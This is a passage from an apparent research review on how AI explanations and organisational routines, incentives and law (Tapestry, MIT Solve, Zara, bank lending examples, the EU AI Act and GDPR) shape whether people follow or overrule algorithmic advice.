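The allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they could not understand, and their results were better with it. This contradicts the usual assumption that explanations raise trust. When the allocators overruled the interpretable model where the two models performed about equally well, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue.

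To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten allocators, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. When the interpretable model recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They made up stories connecting the sales figures to the recommendation, which often gave them a reason to reject it. The researchers call this **overconfident troubleshooting**, because the allocators believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did.

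Allocators could not examine the machine-learning model's reasoning in this way, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. This reassured them when they were unsure, an effect the researchers call **social proofing**. The researchers think the higher acceptance came from the combination of the colleagues' involvement and the allocators' inability to pick apart the model's reasoning.

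The interviews make this account believable, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two models differed in what allocators could see, what data the models used and who had helped build them. An allocator who knew that a promotion was about to start had a good reason to overrule a three-week average that ignored promotions, and less reason to overrule a model that included them. Even when two models are equally accurate on average, staff may find one model's mistakes easier to recognise. The sales results suggest that the overrides did more harm than good overall, but they don't suggest that every override came from overconfidence.

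The result also differs from what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found with apartment prices. In their experiments, people who could see a simple formula were worse at correcting its one glaring mistake. The allocators, who had their own ideas about what would sell, corrected a simple formula too much. Seeing the rule may overwhelm people who know little about the subject and lead those who know more to disagree with it, although no experiment has compared the two groups directly.

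The 2022 working paper appears to be the latest version of the study.

### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for entrepreneurs working on social problems. It received more than 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff normally remove about half before outside judges read the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether a language model could help with this first screening.

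The study used 48 of the 531 applications to a health equity challenge. The 228 screeners were 72 experts (Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates) and 156 students. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: with no AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with its recommendation and a rationale. They made 3,002 decisions in total. A clock on the screen counted down from two and a half minutes for each application.

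Applications had to meet five criteria. Solve's screeners regarded three as factual: whether there was at least a prototype, whether the idea addressed the challenge and whether it depended on technology. They regarded the other two as matters of judgement: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 assessed the criteria separately and wrote about 200 words on each.

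GPT-4 was stricter than the human screeners by design. It was instructed to pass only applications that clearly met the criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark so that it would screen out more than half of them, as Solve wanted. It recommended advancing 42 per cent of applications, while screeners without AI advanced 68 per cent. In interviews, Solve's staff said they tended to give applicants the benefit of the doubt.

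The table shows how often screeners made the decision that GPT-4 recommended. In the column without AI, they agreed with it by coincidence.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advance | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| **Reject on a matter of judgement** | **23.7%** | **44.0%** | **55.5%** |

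Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. Overall agreement was 54 per cent without AI, 73 per cent with unexplained advice and 75 per cent with rationales. After adjusting for slight differences in the mix of applications, the rationales account for about 3 of the 20 points gained. Nearly all of their effect was on recommendations to reject that depended on judgement, where they raised agreement by 11.5 points. They made no detectable difference to the other two kinds of recommendation.

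The overall figure may understate how much this matters at Solve, where two people normally screen each application and discuss it only if they disagree. If both decided independently at the rates in the table, they would reject without discussion about 6 per cent of the applications in the bottom row with no AI, 19 per cent with unexplained advice and 31 per cent with rationales.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the study, reports that the researchers connect the stronger effect on rejections to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A simpler explanation may be that rationales had more disagreement to overcome on rejections. Screeners without AI already agreed with 78 per cent of the recommendations to advance an application, but with only 24 per cent of the rejections based on judgement. Negativity bias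 also doesn't explain why rationales had no added effect on factual rejections.

Careful reading alone can't explain the rationales' effect. Five of them came to about 1,000 words, which would take most people more than two and a half minutes to read, even without looking at the application. Yet screeners with rationales took about as long over each decision as other screeners. Some probably read only the reason for the rejection, and others may have been reassured just to see that there was one.

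Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks for everyone except Solve's own staff. Among screeners who saw rationales, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule a factual rejection. They may have found mistakes by looking harder, or already disagreed and looked for support. It is unclear which, because the researchers did not vary how much people looked.

### Judging quality without a right answer

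Lane and colleagues studied decisions about whether health start-ups deserved a closer look. Researchers cannot look up the right answer to that question, as they can when an AI names a medicine, and a start-up's quality may be hard to measure even years later. The team therefore had to use other people's judgements as the standard, and their conclusion about quality has changed between versions of the paper.

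In the 2024 version, MIT Solve judges rated the 48 applications for fit with the challenge, innovativeness, feasibility and likely impact. Each judge rated six randomly chosen applications, and the researchers averaged the ratings. If screeners choose well, the applications they advance should have higher ratings than the ones they reject. The table shows this difference in rating points.

| Judges' rating | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
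|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The paper concludes that screeners with unexplained advice chose better applications than either of the other groups. The figures support the advantage over screeners without AI much more strongly than the advantage over screeners with rationales, who did slightly better on feasibility and slightly worse on the rest. The standard errors are about 0.05 points, which may be too small because all 3,002 decisions concern the same 48 applications.

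*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference version, reports that both groups of screeners with AI did better than those without it, and that rationales brought no further improvement. It adds that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

The newest account is less favourable to rationales. It is the abstract of a talk for 3 November 2026 by Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, published by the seminar series TECHNIS. According to the abstract, unexplained recommendations improved decisions when measured against an independent expert benchmark, but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners with rationales also made substantially more false negatives, which Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, defines as ideas that screeners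 rejected but the expert panel thought should advance. According to Okoone, the panel had four members, and rationales reduced the opposite mistake of advancing ideas that the experts would have rejected.

| Version | Unexplained advice against no AI | Advice with rationales against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Better | Better in the ratings, though the text emphasises unexplained advice |
| 2025 | Better | Better |
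| **2026** | **Better** | **No improvement** |

The experiment is the same in every version, and Okoone's report of the newest paper gives the same rates of agreement with the AI as the 2024 version. The most likely reason for the change is how the researchers measured quality. The average rating of the chosen applications can rise even while screeners reject more good ones, but a benchmark that labels each application "advance" or "reject" counts every good application they reject.

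Suppose the experts would advance 60 of 100 applications. One group of screeners wrongly rejects 12 good applications and wrongly advances 12 weak ones. A second group wrongly rejects 18 and wrongly advances 6. Both groups make 76 correct decisions, but the second rejects six more good applications. At Solve, a weak application that advances takes up some of an outside judge's reading time, while a good one that screeners reject is out of the competition. For a team checking payments for fraud, wrongly approving a payment might be the worse error.

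All the versions report that rationales did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did. It is less certain whether rationales cancelled out the recommendation's benefit, because a significant improvement in one group and no significant improvement in the other does not prove that the two groups differ. Four experts can also overlook the same things. The benchmark measures agreement with careful reviewers, and some of the ideas they liked will fail.

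The extra wrong rejections also depend partly on how strict the AI was. If the researchers had set a lower pass mark, GPT-4 would have recommended fewer rejections and written fewer rationales for wrong ones. A newer model might also make better recommendations, so people who followed them would make fewer mistakes.

The general pattern of more compliance without better decisions matches the persuasion argument and the laboratory results of Marusich and colleagues. It is stronger evidence than the laboratory results because the applications were real and some of the screeners did this work for a living. But the setting was less realistic than Tapestry's. About 62 people screened each application instead of the usual two, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, so no single decision mattered much.

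### Feedback on results at Zara

Zara's managers set the prices in its clearance sales. An algorithm recommends how far to cut each price, but the managers can ignore it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca studied the managers' choices over seven clearance campaigns.

According to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), managers who followed the advice of Zara's clearance pricing tool in a pilot raised clearance revenue by almost 6 per cent, so Zara introduced it worldwide. Managers then began to ignore its recommendations, sometimes more than half of them. They cut prices that the tool advised leaving alone, and cut others by more than it advised.

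The algorithm was designed to maximise total revenue by the end of the sale, but managers were used to clearing stock as fast as possible and received weekly reports on how much was left. Suppose a store has 100 coats. At €50 it would sell 60 this week, and it could sell the other 40 next week at €30, for a total of €4,200. If it charged €30 straight away, it would sell all 100 this week but take only €3,000. This week's stock report would show 40 unsold coats under the first plan and none under the second.

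The data fit this explanation. Managers followed the tool more closely for products forecast to sell out before the end of the campaign. For those products, clearing stock and raising revenue required much the same decision. Managers who departed from the advice more often earned less revenue, but this is only a correlation. A manager with unpopular stock might have both cut prices early and earned little.

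Zara then changed the managers' dashboards to show the revenue they had achieved in a form that was easier to interpret. Managers followed the tool more afterwards, and the effect was strong among those who had overridden it most.

This feedback explained the managers' own performance, not why the algorithm had recommended a particular price. A manager could learn from it that early price cuts had cost the store money without knowing anything about how the tool predicted demand. It was not outcome feedback either, because no dashboard could show what a coat would have earned at another price.

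The managers who had overridden the tool most also had the most room to change. People at an extreme in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next, so some of their improvement might have happened even with the old dashboard. The pilot suggests that the tool's advice was good, so Zara probably gained from any rise in adherence the new dashboard caused.

### Why the effects went in opposite directions

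| | What people could see | What the researchers compared it with | Effect on following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapestry | The model's rule | A different model with a hidden rule | Lower |
| MIT Solve | Written reasons for each recommendation | The same recommendations without reasons | Higher, mainly for rejections based on judgement |
| Zara | Their own revenue in a clearer form | The earlier dashboard | Higher, especially among frequent overriders |

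The results at Tapestry and Solve differ partly because the studies compared different things. At Solve, the two groups with AI differed only in the rationale, so the difference between their results measures its effect. At Tapestry, the whole model changed. Allocators might have accepted the three-week average even less often without an explanation, but nobody tested that. The Tapestry study shows that a visible rule did not guarantee acceptance, but it is much weaker evidence that showing the rule reduced acceptance.

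A general lack of expertise can't explain why rationales raised compliance at Solve. Most of the screeners there were students, unlike the experienced allocators, although Wright describes all 228 screeners as experienced evaluators. But rationales had much the same overall effect on Solve's experts as on the students. The only clear exception was that rationales influenced students more when the recommendation was to advance an application. The kind of expertise might still help explain the rest of the difference between the two studies. The Solve study counted people as experts if they had a connection to MIT Solve, whereas the allocators decided every week what to send to the same shops.

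The form of the explanation may have mattered more. An allocator shown a weighted average has to work out why the answer is eight handbags, and may notice what the formula leaves out while doing so. A written rationale already gives the reasons. It also concerns only one application, whereas the average follows the same rule for every product, so an allocator who finds one fault in the formula may distrust it everywhere. These differences fit both results, but neither study compared numerical explanations with written ones. Laboratory evidence doesn't support a simple rule either, since He and colleagues found that a dashboard of charts and scores also led people to give up right answers.

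Lane and colleagues attribute the rationales' influence partly to the pressure of rapid screening, and people with two and a half minutes per application had good reason to accept a ready-made argument. But all three conditions had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show that rationales would have less influence on people with more time. At Zara, having more prices to set made managers of the company's own stores more likely to depart from the advice and managers of franchised stores less likely to. Being busy can evidently make people either more or less likely to follow advice, perhaps because falling back on an old habit, such as clearing stock, saves as much effort as accepting the recommendation.

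At Solve, staff helped design the AI, but the same system produced the advice with and without rationales, so staff involvement can't explain the rationales' effect. At Tapestry, colleagues' involvement could explain much of the result, because allocators associated it with the hidden model. If respected colleagues had built the simple average instead, allocators might have accepted its advice more often than the hidden model's. The interviews suggest that involvement mattered, but they can't show how much of the gap in acceptance it caused.

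The Zara case suggests that it matters whether staff share the goal the algorithm was designed for, which the other two studies barely examined. Solve's screeners wanted to give applicants a chance, while the AI was instructed to be strict. Some of their disagreement was about how strict to be, and a rationale about one application could not settle that. An explanation of the algorithm might have failed at Zara for a similar reason, because a manager who understood how it chose prices would still have overridden it if they thought their job was to clear the stock.

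## How individual reliance becomes organisational practice

Zara introduced its pricing tool worldwide, but its managers sometimes ignored more than half of the recommendations. Zara would still count as a user in a survey of AI adoption. Besides adoption, organisational use includes who must consult the AI, who may overrule it, what the organisation records and who is accountable for errors.

Two banks could buy the same lending model, show their officers the same explanations and still use it very differently.

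| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who must consult the AI | Every officer, before reading the file | Every officer, after recording a first opinion |
| Who may overrule it | An officer with a manager's signature | Any officer |
| What the bank records | Overrides and the reasons for them | First opinion, AI's advice, final decision and a one-line reason |
| Who answers for a bad loan | The officer, but only after an override | The officer and the team that runs the model |

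Suppose an officer at the first bank is 90 per cent sure that a recommendation is wrong. Overruling it means certain paperwork and a 10 per cent chance of blame, while following it means neither. Even if an explanation made the officer 99 per cent sure, overruling would still mean paperwork and some chance of blame. Unless officers care about the bank's results in themselves, they will do better by following the AI every time.

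The first bank also learns less from its records, because it cannot tell an officer who checked a recommendation and agreed with it from one who never read it. The second bank could calculate how often its officers correct a mistake after good advice and how often they abandon a correct judgement after bad advice, at least for the loans it approves.

Individuals' habits of relying on AI can become organisational practice through routines, shared beliefs and incentives. This can also happen when several people follow the same AI and so make the same mistakes.

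### Routines for handling disagreement

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied three departments of a large US hospital where radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or estimate the age of a child's bones. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without explanations, which made radiologists in all three departments less certain.

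All three departments had adopted AI, but the radiologists in only one consistently took its results into account in their final judgements. They had developed what the researchers call **AI interrogation practices**, which are ways of relating the AI's claims to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments had no such practices and did not use the AI's results in their final decisions.

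A bank could set up a similar routine. When an officer disagrees with the model's output, the officer might check the two largest items in the feature attribution against the applicant's records and then write down whether the records support the officer's view or the model's output. This would take time on every disputed file, and a busy branch might soon drop the routine.

The hospital study suggests that staff who have no agreed way to handle a disagreement with the AI may settle it by not using the AI's results. It does not show that interrogation practices improve diagnoses. The departments used different tools and looked for different conditions, so something else may explain why only one used the AI's results. Using those results also helps only when they are right. Because the tools gave no reasons for their results, the study cannot show whether explanations would have helped the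 other two departments.

Sometimes the person who receives an AI's advice has no authority to act on it. For *“Rolling Up the Leaf Node” To New Levels of Analysis*, Valentine and Hinds (2021) spent ten months observing an online clothing retailer that they call AlgoCo. Its more than 200 fashion buyers divided decisions among themselves according to the organisation chart. Data scientists then built an algorithm to weigh the choices about every item of clothing in one formula. The algorithm's ways of dividing up the decisions often conflicted with the buyers' existing roles.

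Suppose an algorithm recommends buying fewer sweaters and more jackets, because customers keep a larger share of the jackets they receive. A good explanation might convince the sweater buyer, who cannot order jackets, so someone with authority over both budgets has to decide. At AlgoCo, buyers and planners had to change their roles and hierarchy before they could use the new tools.

Valentine and Hinds chose AlgoCo because it was unusual. It had more than 100 algorithmic tools in use and an algorithms department of about 100 people, whose head reported directly to the chief executive. A company where data scientists have less power might keep its organisation chart and abandon the tool.

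### How one person's experience becomes a shared belief

Staff also learn about an AI from each other. Übellacker (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, interviewed seven experts in introducing AI to organisations and grouped their statements into broader themes. The resulting account has three parts:

1. People run into an AI's limitations and try to make sense of them.
2. They compare experiences with colleagues, often with help from "champions" who promote the system and support its users.
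3. The organisation turns what they have learned into formal rules.

According to Übellacker, first-hand experience of an AI's limitations made people's expectations more realistic and also increased their trust, mainly where colleagues and champions supported them. A loan officer who knows that a model handles self-employed applicants badly might, for example, feel safer relying on it for everyone else.

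Sharing experience could make it much easier to learn from explanations. A loan officer working alone might need about 1,000 loans to learn that those the AI justified by a recent pay rise default more often. Twenty officers with 50 loans each could notice this together if the bank stored each explanation with the loan's eventual outcome and somebody compared them. The bank could then require officers to check such loans by hand, which would benefit new officers from their first day.

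False beliefs can spread in the same way. One officer's story about a disastrous loan may lead a whole team to distrust the model. A respected champion of the model may persuade a team to stop checking its output, much as colleagues' involvement reassured the allocators at the fashion company.

Seven interviews can suggest how beliefs spread, but they can't show how often this happens or whether it leads to better decisions. The people interviewed were experts in introducing AI, who may remember their successes as more orderly than they were. The outcome studied was also organisational readiness, meaning how well prepared an organisation is to adopt AI, and a bank that is well prepared to adopt a model could still approve the wrong loans.

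### Incentives to look away

Staff may have reasons not to read an explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which 2,512 people recruited online acted as lending officers. They reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000 loans from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. Participants saw each applicant's income, race, gender and family size, along with an AI's prediction of default risk.

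In every pair, the AI gave one applicant less than a 10 per cent chance of default and the other more than 90 per cent. Participants could fund only the applicant with the lower predicted risk, or overrule the AI and approve both loans. Before deciding, they could look at an explanation that might have shown whether race or gender had influenced the prediction. A randomly chosen group earned a higher bonus if the borrower repaid.

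Participants were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. Chan suggests that people avoid information that could complicate a decision or make them morally uncomfortable. Someone who doesn't know that race affected the score can follow the score and collect the bonus without feeling guilty.

Some participants may have seen no use for the explanation. With predicted risks of under 10 and over 90 per cent, the more profitable applicant was obvious, and an explanation could change the choice only by showing that the prediction was badly wrong. Participants who were paid according to repayment might have skipped it to save time rather than to avoid bad news about bias.

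Loan officers who earn bonuses when loans are repaid have little reason to open the explanations of an AI model's decisions, so their bank may never notice that the model treats applicants of different races differently. Providing explanations to these officers would not solve the problem. The bank could instead have someone whose pay doesn't depend on repayment look for discrimination.

Incentives also matter when the AI is very reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon modelled what it costs to motivate people to check an AI that rarely fails, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. In their model, as the AI improves, people have to examine more correct output to find each mistake, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

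A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that checking a file costs the officer $c$ = £2 worth of effort and always reveals an error if there is one. The bank can't see who checks. It can see only whether a mistake got through, so it pays a bonus $B$ on every file that turns out to be free of mistakes. If the AI is wrong with probability $e$, an officer who checks gains $B - c$, and one who doesn't gains $(1-e)B$ on average. Checking is worthwhile for the officer when

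$$B - c \geq (1-e)B, \quad \text{which means} \quad B \geq \frac{c}{e}.$$

If each undetected mistake costs the bank £10,000, its options are as follows.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per file | Average loss per file without checking | Cheaper option for the bank |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | £20 | £1,000 | Pay for checking |
| 5% | £40 | £500 | Pay for checking |
| 1% | £200 | £100 | Accept the losses |
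| 0.1% | £2,000 | £10 | Accept the losses |

When the AI's error rate is 1 per cent, a check still costs the officer only £2 and would save the bank £100 on average. But the bank would have to pay a £200 bonus to be sure that the officer checks, so it stops paying and nobody checks. Its total cost is then £100 per file, compared with £20 when the AI made ten times as many mistakes. Bastani and Cachon similarly conclude that an organisation may sensibly prefer a less reliable AI because people pay more attention to it. In this example, the problem disappears again once the AI is reliable enough that losses fall to £10 per file, which is less than any of the bonuses.

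Explanations could make the problem better or worse. If an explanation let the officer check a file for 50p worth of effort instead of £2, the bonus needed at a 1 per cent error rate would fall from £200 to £50, and checking would be worth paying for. But a persuasive explanation that officers cannot check might lead them to believe that the AI was wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, and the bank would then have to offer £400.

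It also helps if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose all the errors of the 1 per cent AI fall in one recognisable tenth of the files. The error rate in those files is then 10 per cent, so the bank needs to pay £20 for each of them and nothing for the rest, an average of £2 per file. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, organisations benefit more from an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than from one that is uniformly reliable.

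The bank could instead pay officers £200 for each error they catch, which would also cost only £2 per file on average. But officers might then report errors that do not exist, and nobody can prove that a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank could also plant files with known errors, so that officers who skip their checks get caught more often. Many professionals also check their work out of pride or duty, which this simple example leaves out. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

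### Why more reviewers may not catch more errors

Organisations often ask several people to review an important decision, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. Suppose three reviewers each judge 80 per cent of cases correctly, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

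The group is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. Now suppose that all three see advice from the same AI, which is also right 80 per cent of the time, and follow it in every case because they find its explanations convincing. The majority is then right only 80 per cent of the time, so the bank gains no accuracy by paying three people instead of one.

This can matter even when reviewers follow the AI only some of the time. Suppose each reviewer follows it in a random share $d$ of cases and otherwise makes an independent judgement, which is right with probability 0.8. Each reviewer is then right with probability $d + 0.8(1-d)$ when the AI is right, but only $0.8(1-d)$ when it is wrong.

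| Share of cases in which each reviewer follows the AI | Accuracy of each reviewer | Accuracy of the majority |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 25% | 80% | 88.1% |
| 50% | 80% | 84.8% |
| 75% | 80% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 80.0% |

Individual reviewers' accuracy, shown in the middle column, never changes. The bank's review process lost up to 9.6 percentage points of accuracy, but only at the group level, so an experiment that tested reviewers one at a time would find that explained advice had done no harm.

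Agreement between reviewers also becomes a weaker sign that they are right as they rely more on the AI. Three independent reviewers all give the same answer in 52 per cent of cases, and that answer is right 98.5 per cent of the time. If each follows the AI in half of all cases, they agree in 64 per cent of cases but are then right only 93.1 per cent of the time. If they always follow it, they always agree, and are right 80 per cent of the time. A manager who treats unanimous decisions as safe would become more confident even as those decisions became less reliable.

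These figures overstate the loss for most organisations. Real reviewers read the same file and often had the same training, so they share some mistakes even without AI, and their majority vote would be right less than 89.6 per cent of the time. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time would also be more accurate than the majority vote of three independent reviewers, so following it would be the better policy.

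The evidence that explanations have this effect is indirect. Agreement rates at MIT Solve suggest that rationales would lead pairs of screeners to reject more applications without discussion, but no experiment seems to have randomised explanations across whole review panels and measured the panels' accuracy.

An organisation can protect its reviewers' independence fairly cheaply. A bank could ask two reviewers to decide without seeing the AI's advice, then count the AI as the third vote. If the reviewers and the AI are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Three such reviewers would be equally accurate, but the bank would have to pay one more person.

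Shared errors can extend beyond one organisation. Suppose an applicant who would repay applies to three banks, each of which wrongly refuses 20 per cent of such applicants. If the banks' errors are independent, all three refuse the applicant with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8 per cent. If their officers all follow the same vendor's model, the probability is 20 per cent, because an applicant refused by one bank is refused by all three.

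### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between two kinds of organisation. A **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A **deployer** uses a system under its own authority. A bank that buys its lending model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

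The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. The table below draws on the GDPR and on the current text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What the rule requires |
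|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough to interpret and use properly, with instructions that state its accuracy and limitations |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | People at risk from the system | A design that lets staff understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it |
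| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | A person whom the decision affects | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisation that controls the personal data | A person subject to a fully automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved and, in many cases, a chance to contest the decision before a human |

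Under Article 13, the instructions must describe, "where applicable", a system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not require every system to explain each output. A provider could probably meet much of the duty with good documentation of where the model performs badly, which may help officers more than a feature attribution would.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can disregard or reverse its output. The first bank in the opening example formally allows this, but its officers have good reason not to do it. Awareness of over-reliance is also a modest goal, since an officer may know about the tendency and still follow bad advice. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts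 on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. The checks need to be separate because a second person who defers to the same explanation as the first adds little.

Article 86 covers decisions in which a person takes part as well as fully automated ones. It applies when a deployer relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes systems used in critical infrastructure.

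Explaining the model's score would probably not satisfy Article 86, because the person affected can ask about the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision itself. If a loan officer refused an applicant partly because the business plan was unconvincing, the bank would have to include that reason, which it can do only if the officer recorded it. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), written by the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center for Austria's social affairs ministry, guides businesses on answering such requests.

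The Court of Justice of the EU clarified the GDPR's requirements in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency had automatically assessed her credit as inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

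The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers to what extent the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

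A bank cannot always avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an officer sign off on each one. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Whether the rules apply may therefore depend on how officers use the score in practice.

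### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the products they belong to, such as certain medical devices.

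Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But nobody can use it yet because, according to Commission slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), no system counts as high-risk until the rules on classification apply. The slides describe an earlier proposal, but the final law postponed the same sections, so the right should become usable for credit decisions in December 2027.

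Even then, many systems may fall outside the rules. Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduced a lending model in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could apparently keep using it without meeting the new duties. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. In the meantime, an applicant would have to rely on other law, mainly the GDPR.

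The postponed rules also include the duty to disclose the use of high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that deployers must tell people when such a system is involved in decisions about them, and must tell workers before using one in the workplace. This matters because an applicant who does not know that the bank used AI is unlikely to ask what part it played.

### Why people may be owed reasons anyway

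Even if explanations barely improve officers' decisions, a bank may have reason to produce them because they can help applicants correct mistakes that officers miss. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because its records are wrong. An officer has no reason to doubt a recorded income of £13,000, but an applicant who earns £30,000 will spot the error if an explanation mentions it. If 20 of the 50 appeal successfully, the bank has corrected 20 decisions that explanations to its officers would not have changed. The standard experiment does not measure these corrections because it ends with the officer's decision.

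*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, mainly argues that people who cannot see why an organisation made a decision cannot challenge one that is unfair, discriminatory or wrong, and that organisations then use AI without enough scrutiny. The argument is strongest for factual mistakes. An explanation given to one applicant is much less likely to reveal discrimination, which usually becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions.

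There is also a moral argument for explaining decisions that does not depend on how many mistakes people find. Being refused a loan may change where someone can live or whether they can start a business. Giving reasons treats the applicant as someone who can respond, just as a court gives reasons to the losing side even when an appeal would fail. On this view, an experiment on loan officers' accuracy cannot settle whether applicants deserve reasons.

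When a bank gives reasons for its decisions, staff have to prepare them, and some applicants will use them to look safer without becoming so, for instance by moving a debt into a relative's name. These drawbacks may justify limiting how much detail the bank gives, but they are a weak argument for giving refused applicants no reasons.

A more serious problem is that the reasons may be false, and a false reason can leave an applicant worse off than no explanation. Suppose the bank tells the applicant who owes £14,000 that it would have approved her if she had owed £6,000. She spends two years paying off £8,000 and applies again, but the model refuses her because of her postcode, which also determined the first decision.

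## What evidence would test an account spanning decisions, people and organisations

Most laboratory experiments measure an explanation's effect only on individual decisions, and field studies that measure an organisation's results seldom vary the explanation alone. A test of the full account would have to vary only the explanation and measure its effects on both individual decisions and the organisation's results. It would also have to allow for officers in the same team influencing each other.

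### Published frameworks and the links behind them

Reinhard and colleagues built the most detailed framework from their 107 experiments. It separates what people think of an explanation from what they think of the whole system. In the framework, a clear explanation makes the system seem transparent, which affects trust, then acceptance of the advice, then performance. The experiments cover the early steps in this sequence best. Explanations consistently made systems seem more transparent, but their effects on trust were mixed. Only a small share measured task performance, and their results were contradictory. Few experiments took place in the field.

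The framework covers only accuracy, time and engagement with the system, so it leaves out a team's incentives and a bank's losses. Reinhard and colleagues do cite one experiment, by Brito Duarte and colleagues, that compared individuals with groups. It found that people tended to over-rely on AI more when they had no explanations.

*Trust in AI*, from the Norwegian research institute IFE, describes a second framework, which Solberg and colleagues (2022) wrote for organisations. It connects trust, perceived risk and reliance on AI decision aids. *Trust Us* has a similar framework, in which people weigh their trust in a system against the risk they see and then form an intention to rely on it. A loan officer might therefore trust the bank's model equally on a £500 loan and a £50,000 loan, but follow it only on the smaller one. Both frameworks are proposals for research to test.

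*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes social transparency, the framework that takes the most account of the organisation. It adds a record of what each colleague did with earlier recommendations, when and why. A loan officer might see that a colleague overruled the model on a similar farm loan last spring because it did not account for a subsidy. In a study of AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, this context helped people calibrate their trust and act together. But the study used interviews about an imagined system, so it cannot show that decisions improved.

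| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Explanation to perceived transparency | Many experiments, mostly positive |
| Explanation to trust | Many experiments, mixed results |
| Explanation to reliance | Many experiments, usually more acceptance of advice |
| Explanation to decision quality | Fewer experiments, small average benefit |
| Team conditions to the effect of explanations | Mostly proposals and interviews |
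| Better decisions to organisational results | Mostly proposals |

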